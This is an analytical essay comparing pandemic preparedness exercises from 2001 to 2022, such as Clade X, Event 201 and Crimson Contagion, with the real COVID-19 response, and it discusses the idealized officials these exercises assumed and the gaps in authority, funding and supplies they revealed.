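# Pandemic preparedness exercises compared with the real COVID-19 response, and what the comparison teaches designers of AI crisis exercises

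## Pandemic exercises and preparedness indices before 2020

In a pandemic exercise, organizers write a story about an outbreak and ask the people who would have to respond to it, or people standing in for them, to make decisions as the story unfolds. Governments, research centers and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran many of these exercises between 2001 and 2019. At the end of 2019, a new coronavirus began to spread in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The disease it caused, COVID-19, put officials in the kind of situation that the exercises had simulated. Comparing the exercises with the real response also matters outside public health, because since 2024 organizers have been running the same kind of exercise for crises involving artificial intelligence (AI).

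Biosecurity specialists took the idea of pandemic exercises from military war games. According to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (August 2020), they wanted both to find out where health systems would break and to scare policymakers into fixing them. Think Global Health, an online magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, traces American warnings about new infections from the 1990s through the anthrax attacks of 2001, the SARS outbreak of 2003, the bird flu alarm of 2005 and the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009.

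By the late 2010s, exercises were routine. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* counts 56 that WHO supported between 2016 and 2019, 46 of them about epidemics or pandemics. National governments also ran their own. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* lists three in Britain between 2016 and 2018, a German influenza exercise in 2007, and one that Germany held with WHO and World Bank representatives around the 2017 G20 meeting.

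A preparedness index is a score that sums up a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The best known, the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), first appeared in October 2019 and scored 195 countries. In the Joint External Evaluation, which WHO oversees, national and outside experts review a country's capacities.

### How an exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without actually opening a warehouse or telephoning a hospital. WHO's manual for exercise planners (2017) describes the setting as informal and low-stress, and notes that a tabletop is the only type of exercise that does not need an existing response plan.

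In a functional exercise, real agencies carry out their coordination tasks (requests, reports, decisions) against a simulated emergency, under time pressure. The movement of resources is usually simulated, according to the US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* describes one that Vietnam's health ministry ran in 2018. The exercise began with a single invented case of severe pneumonia at a hospital, which local staff had to notice and report upward.

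In a wargame, players' choices change what happens next, and there are often opposing sides. People also use the word loosely, as in Scientific American's headline, which applies it to two decades of exercises, most of which were discussions around a table.

All types of exercise have much the same parts. The organizers write a scenario, or storyline, in advance and present it to participants through injects, which are pieces of news or information meant to provoke a response. In Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, the injects were briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, *Dark Winter* script, 2001). Each participant has a role, which may be their own job or somebody else's.

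Adjudication means the rules or judgments that decide what follows from a player's choice. If a player acting as president closes the airports, a person or a rule has to decide how long the closure takes, whether airlines comply, and whether it slows the disease. HSEEP allows game designers to script these consequences beforehand or decide them during play. Many tabletop exercises have very little adjudication, and the discussion moves on to the next inject.

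The last part is the after-action report, a written account of what the exercise showed and what should change. American practitioners use the same term for reports on real emergencies, while WHO prefers "exercise report" for those on exercises.

### The main exercises, 2001 to 2019

Seven exercises recur in discussions of COVID-19. All are American, British or transatlantic, so they poorly represent exercises worldwide, but they have the fullest public records.

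| Exercise and date | Organizer | Type | Imagined disease | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 22–23, 2001 | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, with three US partner organizations | Tabletop | Smallpox, released in a covert attack | Mostly former senior US officials, as the National Security Council |
| Atlantic Storm, January 14, 2005 | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, with two transatlantic partners | Tabletop | Smallpox, released by terrorists | Current and former officials, as leaders at a transatlantic summit |
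| Alice, February 2016 | Public Health England | Tabletop | MERS, a coronavirus disease | British health officials |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Functional | H2N2 influenza | British government departments, health services and local responders |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Tabletop | Respiratory virus engineered in a laboratory | Current and former US officials, as the president's advisers |
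| Crimson Contagion, August 13–16, 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Functional | H7N9 influenza | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and others |
| Event 201, October 18, 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | Tabletop | New coronavirus from farm animals | 15 leaders from business, government and public health |

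The exercises varied widely in scale. Event 201 lasted three and a half hours in a New York hotel, with recorded news broadcasts and an invited audience of nearly 130, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* page. Crimson Contagion lasted four days and involved more than 35 operations centers, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The exercise's forecasters projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

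Accounts of Cygnus differ on who ran it. *How the nations should gear up for future pandemics* credits the National Health Service in England, but Public Health England wrote the official report. The same article says the exercise was meant to test emergency plans under strain and to get health authorities used to the kinds of decisions they would have to make in a pandemic.

### COVID-19 from the first cases to the first vaccines

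The real event moved through these stages.

- December 2019: Doctors in Wuhan see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On December 31 the city's health commission announces a cluster of cases.
- January 20, 2020: Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes from person to person. The same day WHO announces that it will convene an emergency committee, as Global Health Now's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported that week.
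- January 23: Chinese authorities lock down Wuhan.
- January 30: WHO declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, at that time its highest formal alert.
- February 6–29: The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ships test kits to public health laboratories, which find within days that the kits do not work. On February 29 the Food and Drug Administration clears some laboratories to use tests of their own.
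- March 11: WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic.
- Late July: Known deaths stand at around 650,000 worldwide and more than 150,000 in the United States, by Scientific American's figures.
- December 2020: Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2 and gives the first dose outside a trial on December 8. The United States follows with its own authorization on December 11.

### The idealized actor

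An idealized actor is a simulated official who is better informed, better motivated or more able to get orders carried out than the real office-holder would be. For example, a health minister in a tabletop exercise might read the whole briefing, believe it, face no upcoming election and say, "We should expand testing." The facilitator then continues the discussion as if the laboratories had already done so. Ordinary design decisions can create an idealized actor unintentionally, and this can happen in four places.

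An exercise's scenario, including the moment at which play begins, limits which decisions officials practice. Crimson Contagion opened 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the HHS secretary had already declared a public health emergency and WHO had declared a pandemic. HHS had a sensible reason for starting late, since it wanted to exercise coordination across a country where infections were already widespread. But the late start left out the weeks in which officials have to decide whether to believe the warnings, and the scenario assumed they had already decided correctly. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* found that most exercises in six Asian countries dealt with early containment and neglected the later phases, so those exercises did not require officials to sustain a response.

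*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) argues that countries rehearsed mostly for influenza and that this may have shaped what decision makers expected in 2020. Its evidence is preliminary, and the table above supports it only partly, with two influenza exercises and two coronavirus exercises. The 56 exercises that WHO supported usually involved cholera, Ebola or invented diseases, and only three used avian influenza. Still, the two influenza exercises in the table, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, were the only two in which agencies did their actual work, and habits probably form in exercises of that kind.

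Designers also choose the players. Many players in the tabletop exercises were former cabinet members and public health leaders, and people who agree to spend a day discussing pandemics already take them seriously.

Role instructions are easier to overlook. They set what a role knows, wants and has the power to do, so if the brief for a finance minister omits a budget fight or last week's reassuring speech, the player does not have to deal with either. The organizers of Event 201 gave players the task of leading the policy response, which built a willingness to lead into their roles. Functional exercises have a similar problem. HHS set up a Simulation Cell, a group of staff who stood in for the states, agencies and companies that were not taking part. The people running such a cell decide how helpful or obstructive the absent organizations will be.

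When nobody in an exercise judges the consequences of players' decisions, any action a player announces is treated as done, and done well. When controllers do manage the consequences, they may also manage the players. According to HSEEP, controllers in functional exercises typically work from a master list of events to keep play within "predefined boundaries", and a player who decided to ignore the outbreak would soon hit those boundaries. Evaluators then compare what players did with what the plans require. WHO's manual says exercises should test processes and procedures, "not the responders themselves". This rule is good for training, because people learn badly when they fear a grade, but it also leaves no natural place in an after-action report to record that the person in charge did not want to act.

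Exercises with idealized, cooperative officials are the right way to test whether a plan can work when everybody tries hard. A plan that fails with such officials will almost certainly fail with real ones, but success is only weak evidence that it would work in practice.

### Rehearsing and forecasting

Soon after the outbreak in Wuhan became news, people began asking whether Event 201 had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran the exercise, responded on January 24, 2020, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. The center wrote that it had modeled a fictional coronavirus and had explicitly said at the time that this was not a prediction. It also said it was not now predicting that the new virus would kill 65 million people, the death toll in the exercise's scenario.

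A forecaster states what will happen, ideally with a probability, and others can score the forecast afterwards. An exercise organizer picks a scenario because it is useful to practice on. It would therefore be silly to fault Crimson Contagion because the real virus was not influenza, or to give Event 201 much credit because its scenario used a coronavirus. With dozens of exercises on record, some were bound to resemble the next pandemic.

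The organizers' purposes differed too. Eric Toner, who led the Event 201 team, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* that the center's exercises were "primarily educational tools", meant to show leaders how disruptive a pandemic could be. HHS wanted to find gaps in plans and policies, and neither purpose required the scenarios to predict 2020 accurately.

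But in the January statement, the center also wrote that the exercise served to highlight challenges "that would likely arise in a very severe pandemic". That is a conditional forecast, and we can check it against COVID-19. Any lesson that an organizer draws from an exercise depends on a similar claim about how people and institutions would behave. So a mismatch with 2020 counts against an exercise only where its lessons depended on what turned out differently.

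Judged that way, the exercises got some things right. Scientific American credits them with anticipating leaky travel bans, equipment shortages, misinformation and the scramble for vaccines. The officials who took part did not always perform well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page reports "fault lines" between levels of government and between agencies. The center's *Atlantic Storm* page describes that exercise's set-up, and Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that its players were reluctant to share vaccine with countries that had little. HHS reported that participants in Crimson Contagion were confused about who had the authority to do what.

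The officials portrayed in these exercises were muddled and sometimes selfish, but they were trying to stop the disease. Scientific American found no simulation that explored what would happen if a White House sidelined its own public health agency. A comparison with 2020 needs to check whether the failings each exercise left out were the ones that mattered, and whether including them would have changed its lessons.

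## Who played the leaders in the tabletop exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counts Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm, Clade X and Event 201 as one series. In each exercise, a small group of prominent people played the leaders who would have to handle a pandemic. How closely they resembled real leaders depended on whom the organizers invited, what the organizers told them, how much simulated time each day covered, and what happened when players gave an order that would likely have gone wrong in reality.

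### Event 201

Event 201, the last exercise in the series, took place about ten weeks before Wuhan announced its cluster of cases. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), the fifteen players took their real or former professional roles. Martin Knuchel, who ran crisis management for Lufthansa's airlines, spoke as an airline crisis manager, for example. None of the players had been elected to the jobs they represented. Seven came from companies, including the hotel chain Marriott, the drug company Johnson & Johnson and the public relations firm Edelman. One came from the Gates Foundation, one came from the UN Foundation, and one was a former World Bank director. Three were serving government officials: George Gao, head of China's disease control agency; Stephen Redd, a deputy director of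 the American one; and Lavan Thiru, who represented Singapore's monetary authority in New York. The remaining two, Avril Haines and Jane Halton, had held senior posts in the American and Australian governments.

The players together formed an invented board, which reports of the day call either the Pandemic Emergency Board or the Pandemic Response Board. Panorama Global's *Let's Not Wait for the Real Event 201 to Prepare* points out that the world had no such standing body. The board's job was to recommend actions, which makes for a good discussion, but because it gave no orders, the players never had to deal with anyone refusing to follow them.

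In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to farm workers in Brazil. It spreads slowly at first, then through hospitals, then very quickly through the crowded, poor districts of South American megacities. Air travelers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Cases double every week in the early months. No vaccine can be ready within the first year, and the only available drug helps patients but does little to limit the spread.

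The players worked through this in rounds. A recorded news broadcast updated the story, staff from the center gave a briefing, and Tom Inglesby, the center's director, led a discussion. The first round covered medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and other supplies used against a disease. The next rounds covered trade and travel, then finance, then communication. In effect, the organizers asked the board how to share scarce supplies, whether to keep borders open, where to send emergency money and how to answer false rumors. After an epilogue video, the group held a hotwash, an immediate debriefing.

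The scenario stopped 18 months into the pandemic, with 65 million people dead. By then the disease was spreading more slowly because fewer people were left to infect. The organizers expected it to continue until a vaccine arrived or 80 to 90 percent of the world had been exposed, and then to persist as a childhood illness.

Afterwards, the center, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation published seven recommendations. They wanted governments and companies to agree in advance how to use corporate logistics and social media in a pandemic, enlarge international stockpiles, and keep travel and trade going. They also wanted them to pay for more capacity to develop and make vaccines, treatments and tests, and to do more to counter false information. They called on business leaders to campaign for preparedness, and on bodies such as the World Bank to find more emergency money for economies.

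The recommendations allow for governments that overreact or act selfishly. The organizers expected fear to push leaders into unjustified border closures and import bans, and they expected countries to hold on to scarce medicines. But none of the seven recommendations deals with a government that plays the disease down. The advice on misinformation has the same gap, because it assumes that health authorities send out accurate messages and that falsehoods come from elsewhere.

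The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said the issues in Event 201 "could be solved with sufficient political will, financial investment, and attention". It used nearly the same words about Clade X. The organizers hoped to create political will in the audience, but the players already had it, as do most people who volunteer for such exercises.

The compressed timeline also made things easier for the players. The exercise fit 18 months into three and a half hours, so each hour covered about five months. At that speed, players don't have to defend in the ninth month what they told the public in the second, and they don't get tired, lose their jobs or wait three weeks for a laboratory result.

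### Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm

The two early exercises, Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, compressed time much less. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Dark Winter ran over two days at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, and consisted of three National Security Council meetings spread over two simulated weeks. Atlantic Storm covered only a summit. A two-week scenario leaves out the long middle of an epidemic, but less has to happen between meetings.

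The former officials who took part in these early exercises included Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Clinton, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of WHO, according to Scientific American. People like this suit the roles because they know how cabinet meetings work and have lost arguments with other departments. In the exercises, power struggles between federal and state leaders slowed the response while the epidemic kept doubling, hospitals could not cope with the patients, and vaccine stockpiles ran out.

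Former officials who play leaders cannot easily recreate the pressure of holding office, because they have no approval rating to protect, no party to keep together and no recent rash statements to defend.

The plots may also have made these leaders more united. In Dark Winter the terrorists struck American shopping malls, as Pearce recalled in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (2019), and Atlantic Storm and Clade X also began with deliberate attacks. An attack gives a government an enemy, and a president gains little by telling voters not to worry about the attack. A natural outbreak, with mild cases and an economy at stake, makes denial much more tempting. Of the four exercises, only Event 201 used a natural outbreak, and most of its players were not politicians.

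### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X as a full day of meetings in a Washington hotel, before an invited audience of nearly 150. Ten players formed a committee that advised the president. The center's *Clade X* page profiles nine of them, and eight of those were former officials. Julie Gerberding, who had directed the CDC from 2002 to 2009, played the CDC director. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the Senate majority leader. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, played the health secretary. The ninth, Susan Brooks of Indiana, was a sitting member of Congress.

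In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted fewer people on Earth had added genes from the much deadlier Nipah virus to a parainfluenza virus, a relative of common respiratory viruses. The slides that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) put online show the committee's day almost question by question. According to Business Insider, there had been more than 400 cases and 50 deaths worldwide by the first meeting.

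| Meeting, by scenario date | Deaths worldwide so far | Main questions for the players | What the organizers reported at the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2018 | More than 50 | Suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela? Send a large medical mission to Venezuela? | The president suspended travel for four weeks and sent no mission |
| June 1 | More than 632 | How does an apparent biological weapon change the response? Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? Bring Americans home from affected countries? | The governor of Massachusetts agreed to maintain the quarantine; a mass evacuation was planned |
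| June 17 | 7,399 | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? Send troops to Jordan? | A brigade went to Jordan and the disease killed many US troops; the governor of Arizona "relented" after the president met the governors |
| September 15 | About 3.1 million | Who should get the vaccine first? | Epilogue |

The players faced hard questions, and staff briefings described the drawbacks of each option. Before discussing the travel ban, the committee learned that 65 percent of the public wanted it, that the United States traded $170 billion a year with Germany, and that a ban would breach international agreements. Everyone at the table heard the same briefing, so no department could withhold a fact that another needed. The briefings were not always right. On June 17 the staff warned of 0.5 to 2 million American deaths over the coming year, but the scenario ended with 15 million.

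The last column of the table shows where the organizers idealized the scenario. The president was not among the players. They gave advice, and a slide at the next meeting showed what the president had done, so the exercise could not include a president who stopped coming to briefings or told reporters that the committee was exaggerating. Similarly, the governors of Massachusetts and Arizona resisted at first but gave way between meetings. The players had to argue about whether to overrule a governor, but they never had to deal with one who kept refusing.

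The biggest omission is between the third and fourth meetings, when 90 days passed in the story and confirmed and probable cases in the United States rose from 63 to 57,517. By the fourth meeting, many schools had closed, organizers had canceled many public gatherings and the CDC was encouraging people to work from home. No question on the slides had the committee decide whether or when to take any of these steps, although real governments agonized over these decisions in the spring of 2020.

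By the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's numbers, about 98 percent of the deaths in the Clade X scenario came after the players had made their last decision. The center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts the toll at 150 million worldwide within a year, including 15 million in the United States. Press reports give the same worldwide toll but date it to the twentieth month. The 900 million in several headlines was a projection of the toll if vaccine efforts kept failing.

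At least one of these exercises included people still in office. In January 2019 the center adapted Clade X for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) lists players including three sitting members of Congress, a senior CDC official, and Robert Kadlec, then the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response. But the members of Congress sat on a commission devoted to health security, so they already thought the subject mattered.

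### What the players foresaw, and what nobody played

The exercises still predicted much of what happened. In Clade X, travel bans let infected people through because about half of those infected had mild or no symptoms but could still spread the virus. Supplies also ran short, and federal and state leaders gave the public conflicting messages. Almost three years into the real pandemic, the journalist Jacob Stern, in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, also credited the exercises with predicting overwhelmed hospitals and poor coordination between levels of government.

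From 2006 Margaret McCown, then at the National Defense University in Washington, ran influenza games for two years for senior people from Congress, the Pentagon and other federal agencies. Her players concluded that workers without sick leave would find it hard to keep their distance from others, and that the timing of school closures would matter a great deal. By the end of the series they were so pessimistic about drugs and vaccines that they focused on what to do without them. Michigan Public's *Years Before The Pandemic, War Games Predicted A 'Global Tempest'* describes McCown rereading her old article on the games in March 2020 and recognizing the arguments she was hearing on television. Repeated exercises on the same subject can evidently reach mundane but decisive questions that players don't get to in a single morning.

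Reporting in 2020 found two large gaps. One was testing, which Clade X had covered in one line on a slide saying that the CDC had developed a test. The other was that the White House pushed its own public health agency aside. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings, while the administration told the public that the virus was less serious than health experts said. A scientist with decades in the American public health system, speaking anonymously to Scientific American, compared the response to a car with fuel and working brakes, saying "if the driver doesn't want to use the car, you're not going anywhere".

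Including a public conflict between the president and the CDC director might well have changed the lessons of Clade X, if not the outcome. The exercise ended with six goals for the United States, among them faster vaccine development, a stronger national public health system and a security community better prepared for epidemics. These goals do little to help a CDC director who has lost the president's confidence. If the player acting as president had contradicted the CDC director on live television, the committee would have had to discuss whether the agency could publish guidance without White House approval, and how much the states could do alone.

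The players in Clade X discussed who should lead the response, but they assumed the president would listen to that person. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* reports that Brooks wanted somebody to work on the crisis "day in and day out", and that the person in charge was supposed to rank above the agencies and be someone the president listened to. Outside the scenario, some audience members noted that the White House official responsible for pandemics had left a week earlier and that the national security adviser had disbanded his team. Nobody wrote a scenario in which the government ignored its experts, probably in part because a research center that hopes to persuade a sitting government may well prefer not to stage one.

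Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development had a different complaint. He told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists pay too much attention to vaccines and too little to the "middle game", in which a country needs enough staff to test people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. The Clade X slides support his point, since the committee goes straight from the first American outbreaks to the question of who gets the vaccine. Scientific American also reported that several exercises did show the middle game going wrong, but that people turned back to vaccines in the discussions afterwards.

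### What the organizers wanted

The organizers can fairly answer that they set out to educate leaders, and that their critics mostly judge the exercises by a different goal. When Inglesby and his colleagues staged Clade X, the leaders in the White House and Congress had never dealt with a major epidemic. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum, who helped lead Event 201, thought that world leaders were not taking pandemics seriously enough and wanted them to confront the human and economic cost. A large death toll and a famous cast suit that purpose, and a realistic portrayal of an obstinate president might only have distracted people.

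Dark Winter is the organizers' best evidence that an exercise can influence policy. Soon afterward, the US government committed to building a national supply of smallpox vaccine, and in 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which funded research on new infections, among other things. Inglesby credits the exercises, together with the fresh memory of the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, with encouraging Congress to act. The two influences are hard to separate, because the anthrax letters came only a few months after Dark Winter, and Congress needed little persuading after receiving some of them. Still, Dark Winter had drawn influential people's attention to smallpox in particular before the letters, and the government then bought smallpox vaccine.

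McCown's defense is more modest. She and others told NPR that war gamers take officials through their options and leave the priorities to them. Pat Roberts, a Kansas senator who had played in her games, came away convinced that outbreaks were a leading threat, and he pressed the intelligence agencies for years to treat them as one. "You could never get it in the top 10", he said. So even an exercise that fully persuades a senior politician may change little if that politician then has to persuade everybody else.

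### Exercising to the point of failure

Since 2020 the organizers have argued about how hard an exercise should be on its players. Inglesby told Stern that too many exercises are set up to keep participants from feeling demoralized, when they ought to be "exercising to the point of failure". His own scenarios had death tolls of 65 million in Event 201 and 150 million in Clade X. But the news broadcasts in Event 201 were recorded in advance, so nothing the players said could change the toll. Clade X also used prepared videos and seems to have worked in much the same way. An exercise that went to the point of failure in Inglesby's sense would have to show a player that a particular decision or delay had made things worse.

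Jennifer Nuzzo, who worked on Clade X and now directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, sees a danger in making exercises too harsh. She said that overwhelmed people disengage. She compared it to weight training, where people build strength over time and a trainer doesn't start by dropping a 200-pound barbell on their chest. She also thinks many of the failings during COVID-19 came from capacities that existed on paper but that nobody had practiced using, which is an argument for more functional exercises as well as harsher discussions.

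The two positions are compatible if the same people train repeatedly, starting with easy exercises and moving to harder ones. But the famous tabletops were single events. Although Brooks played Clade X twice, most players came once, for a morning or a day, so there was no later session to make harder. Organizers who have a minister for only three hours have to choose between a gentle exercise that flatters the minister and a brutal one that may teach nothing except despair. I suspect most would choose the gentle one, especially with an audience watching.

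### Catastrophic Contagion

In October 2022 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran another exercise, *Catastrophic Contagion*, in Brussels with WHO and the Gates Foundation. The fictional disease was deadlier than COVID-19 and struck children and young people hardest. The players acted as an emergency health advisory board to WHO and had to decide early, on poor information, whether countries should restrict travel or close schools. The center's *Catastrophic Contagion* page reports that they disagreed on both questions, although all of them had lived through the COVID-19 pandemic. Eric Toner, who had led Event 201, told Stern that some participants kept returning to what they had done during that pandemic.

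Stern reports that, unlike the earlier exercises, this one took into account governments' attitudes to expert advice, a change that bears directly on the gap of 2020. The players also had to deal with misinformation and with public resistance to measures such as closures. The center's lessons include the need to act despite "potential political resistance", and it expects misinformation to disrupt future responses even more. In 2019 the organizers had treated political will as the solution, but in 2022 they included its absence among the problems.

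Stern calls the players current and former foreign ministers, but the center describes them as current and former health ministers and senior public health officials. They came from eight countries, including Senegal, Singapore and Germany, and Bill Gates joined them. Health officials give expert advice, and governments' attitudes to that advice were written into the scenario. The center concluded that political leaders must be involved as well as health leaders. Its published list of players includes one former finance minister, Donald Kaberuka of Rwanda, and nobody who had led a government.

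## Authority, money and supplies

Players in the tabletop exercises discussed what agencies should do, while in Crimson Contagion the agencies had to send the requests, find out who was supposed to answer them and write the briefings. HHS prepared for Crimson Contagion's functional exercise in August 2019 by holding an internal tabletop in January and another with Chicago and Illinois in April. In May, federal officials and the participating states met for a two-day seminar on how the federal government would organize its response.

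Besides the federal agencies and hospitals, 74 local health departments and coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos and more than 100 private health organizations took part. The 12 states included New York, Illinois, Arizona and Idaho, and at least one came from each of HHS's ten regions. The federal participants included the CDC, the Pentagon and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the response to hurricanes and other disasters. The federal agencies began with coordination and public messages on the first day, then added information sharing, money and finally how to keep government offices running.

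In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home from Lhasa by way of other Chinese cities. Doctors find the first American case in Chicago, and the virus spreads easily from person to person. The United States has stockpiled H7N9 vaccine, but it does not match the new strain and can serve only as a first, priming dose. Forecasters expect 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalizations and 586,000 deaths.

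HHS sorted its findings under seven headings. The best check on those findings is *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO compared the lessons of earlier exercises with the early response to COVID-19 and interviewed officials from ten states and six FEMA regions, among others. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the counts below show only how common each complaint was among them.

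### Legal authority

Federal plans named HHS as the leader of the response to a flu pandemic, but HHS concluded that no law or directive gave it the means to lead. It could not assign work to other departments and had too little money to pay them for help. In a hurricane, FEMA can assign work to other departments and pay for it, because a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, gives it access to the Disaster Relief Fund. Officials in the exercise could not settle whether a pandemic qualified, because the Act's definition of a major disaster does not mention one.

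Presidential directives conflicted too. One from 2003 put the secretary of homeland security in charge of federal operations, and one from 2016 allowed another department to lead. On the third day the National Security Council called a short-notice online meeting, which 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined. Participants still did not know whether HHS or FEMA would assign their tasks. They also could not work out whether the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government some power over private industry, would let them force companies to produce masks and vaccines.

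HHS led the COVID-19 response until March 2020, when FEMA took over. HHS officials told GAO that past exercises had assumed FEMA would not lead, because the law did not explicitly count a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In its after-action report on Crimson Contagion, HHS had also judged a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely, but President Trump issued one on March 13, 2020. The exercise had correctly shown that HHS was too weak to lead, but its organizers had misjudged how the White House would respond to that weakness. Officials from two states told GAO that past exercises had not dealt with the large role FEMA took on.

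### Funding

HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified a new pandemic strain, mostly for vaccines and other medical supplies. It had limited funds of its own, so Congress would have to appropriate the rest, and the department warned that two months or more could pass between a request and the first spending. The after-action report rarely mentions ordinary politics, but in a footnote the department pointed out that the president had moved about $155 million out of the Disaster Relief Fund in 2019 to support his immigration policies.

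States had trouble using even the federal grants they already held. Illinois and Chicago asked permission to redirect grants to the response. HHS and the CDC gave verbal approval for 30 days but never put it in writing. Without written approval, the money could be used only for its original purpose. Colorado asked how it could use the same kind of grant and got no answer.

The federal government moved faster than this in 2020. Congress passed an $8.3 billion emergency package in early March, less than two weeks after the White House asked for money. HHS also had a quicker way of awarding certain grants by then and used it, according to GAO. The longer delay came before the White House made its request in late February, about five weeks after the first confirmed American case. Crimson Contagion did not cover the decision about when to ask.

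### Planning

Before the exercise, officials from different agencies disagreed about whether the federal plans put HHS in charge of everything or only the medical side, with FEMA handling the wider consequences. The players followed the second reading, which left supporting agencies and states unsure whom to report to. Several states wanted to copy the federal structure so that their staff would have obvious counterparts in Washington, but nobody told them what the structure was.

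On the first day, the New England states asked for help with crisis standards of care, the rules for treating patients when there is not enough staff or equipment. HHS's senior leadership group had not replied by the time the exercise ended. Offices that sent people home to work ran short of laptops and network capacity. Some officials noticed that their plans for keeping government running assumed a short interruption, while a pandemic might last a year or more.

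Agencies did adapt their plans quickly when the real pandemic came. By March 13, 2020 they had rewritten the federal pandemic plan for COVID-19, with one option for HHS to lead and another for FEMA. But FEMA admitted in a January 2021 assessment cited by GAO that federal preparations had not anticipated the size of the response. In 2019 only 25 states listed a pandemic among the main threats in their risk assessments. Officials from one state said that nobody had practiced for a long emergency with high unemployment and lasting economic damage. A four-day exercise could not have given them that practice, but it did show some participants that they needed it.

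### Operational coordination

Many of the problems in the August 2019 exercise were minor. Federal agencies held so many conference calls, with acronyms for titles, that short-staffed state offices could not tell which ones to join. Several states sent questions to Washington that went unanswered for the whole exercise, even after the people running it stepped in. One HHS office sent hospitals and health companies a document containing wrong information.

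HHS and FEMA worked well together. Their leaders met every day, rescheduled briefings that overlapped, and sketched a diagram of counterparts in the two organizations. But FEMA kept asking for guidance on nonmedical matters, and HHS often could not provide it in time. Participants liked having liaison officers from other agencies in their operations centers and wanted more of them.

In 2020 HHS and FEMA staff worked side by side in FEMA's national coordination center, which Department of Homeland Security officials cited to GAO as an example of progress. But officials from eight of the ten states and five of the six FEMA regions described poor coordination between emergency managers and public health officials, especially over supplies.

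### Situational assessment

HHS and FEMA used computer systems that could not exchange information. When a question arrived in FEMA's system, a staff member retyped it into HHS's system, waited for an answer and typed that back into FEMA's. Each agency also sent the White House its own briefing for senior leaders. Federal officials asked some states for a running count of ventilators in use, which those states did not keep and would have found hard to collect.

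Officials from all ten states told GAO that they had problems with information in 2020, including inconsistent federal guidance and uncertainty about what the national stockpile contained. In January 2021 GAO reported that the federal government still had no process to ensure that states and agencies collected COVID-19 data in the same way. The figures that reached Washington were often incomplete or inconsistent, and much the same problem had appeared in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

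### Resources

HHS warned that the United States could not make enough masks, syringes, needles or vaccine for a severe pandemic, and that other countries would keep their supplies for their own citizens. Participants learned this from planning and discussion, since no shortage occurred over the four days, but they learned how requests were handled by making them.

States had no standard request form, so they wrote requests as short essays, and federal staff struggled to tell what the states wanted. When nobody acknowledged a request, the state sent it again, which added to the backlog. Three offices controlled the supplies and tracked them in separate systems. One state asked for its full share of ventilators and vaccine from the federal stockpiles, believing these had already been set aside for it. HHS refused, based on its own view of conditions in that state. The organizers had also decided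 not to rule on requests for antiviral drugs, so states came away unsure how the federal government would handle them in a real pandemic.

GAO reported in June 2020 that demand had soon exceeded everything in the national stockpile. Officials from one state said that the supplies they received did not match what the federal government had publicly announced. Officials had been warned about shortages many times, but few had practiced getting supplies to people during one. GAO found 28 after-action reports that named the skills an exercise was meant to test. None of them listed supply chain security, and only four single exercises and one series listed logistics.

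### Public information

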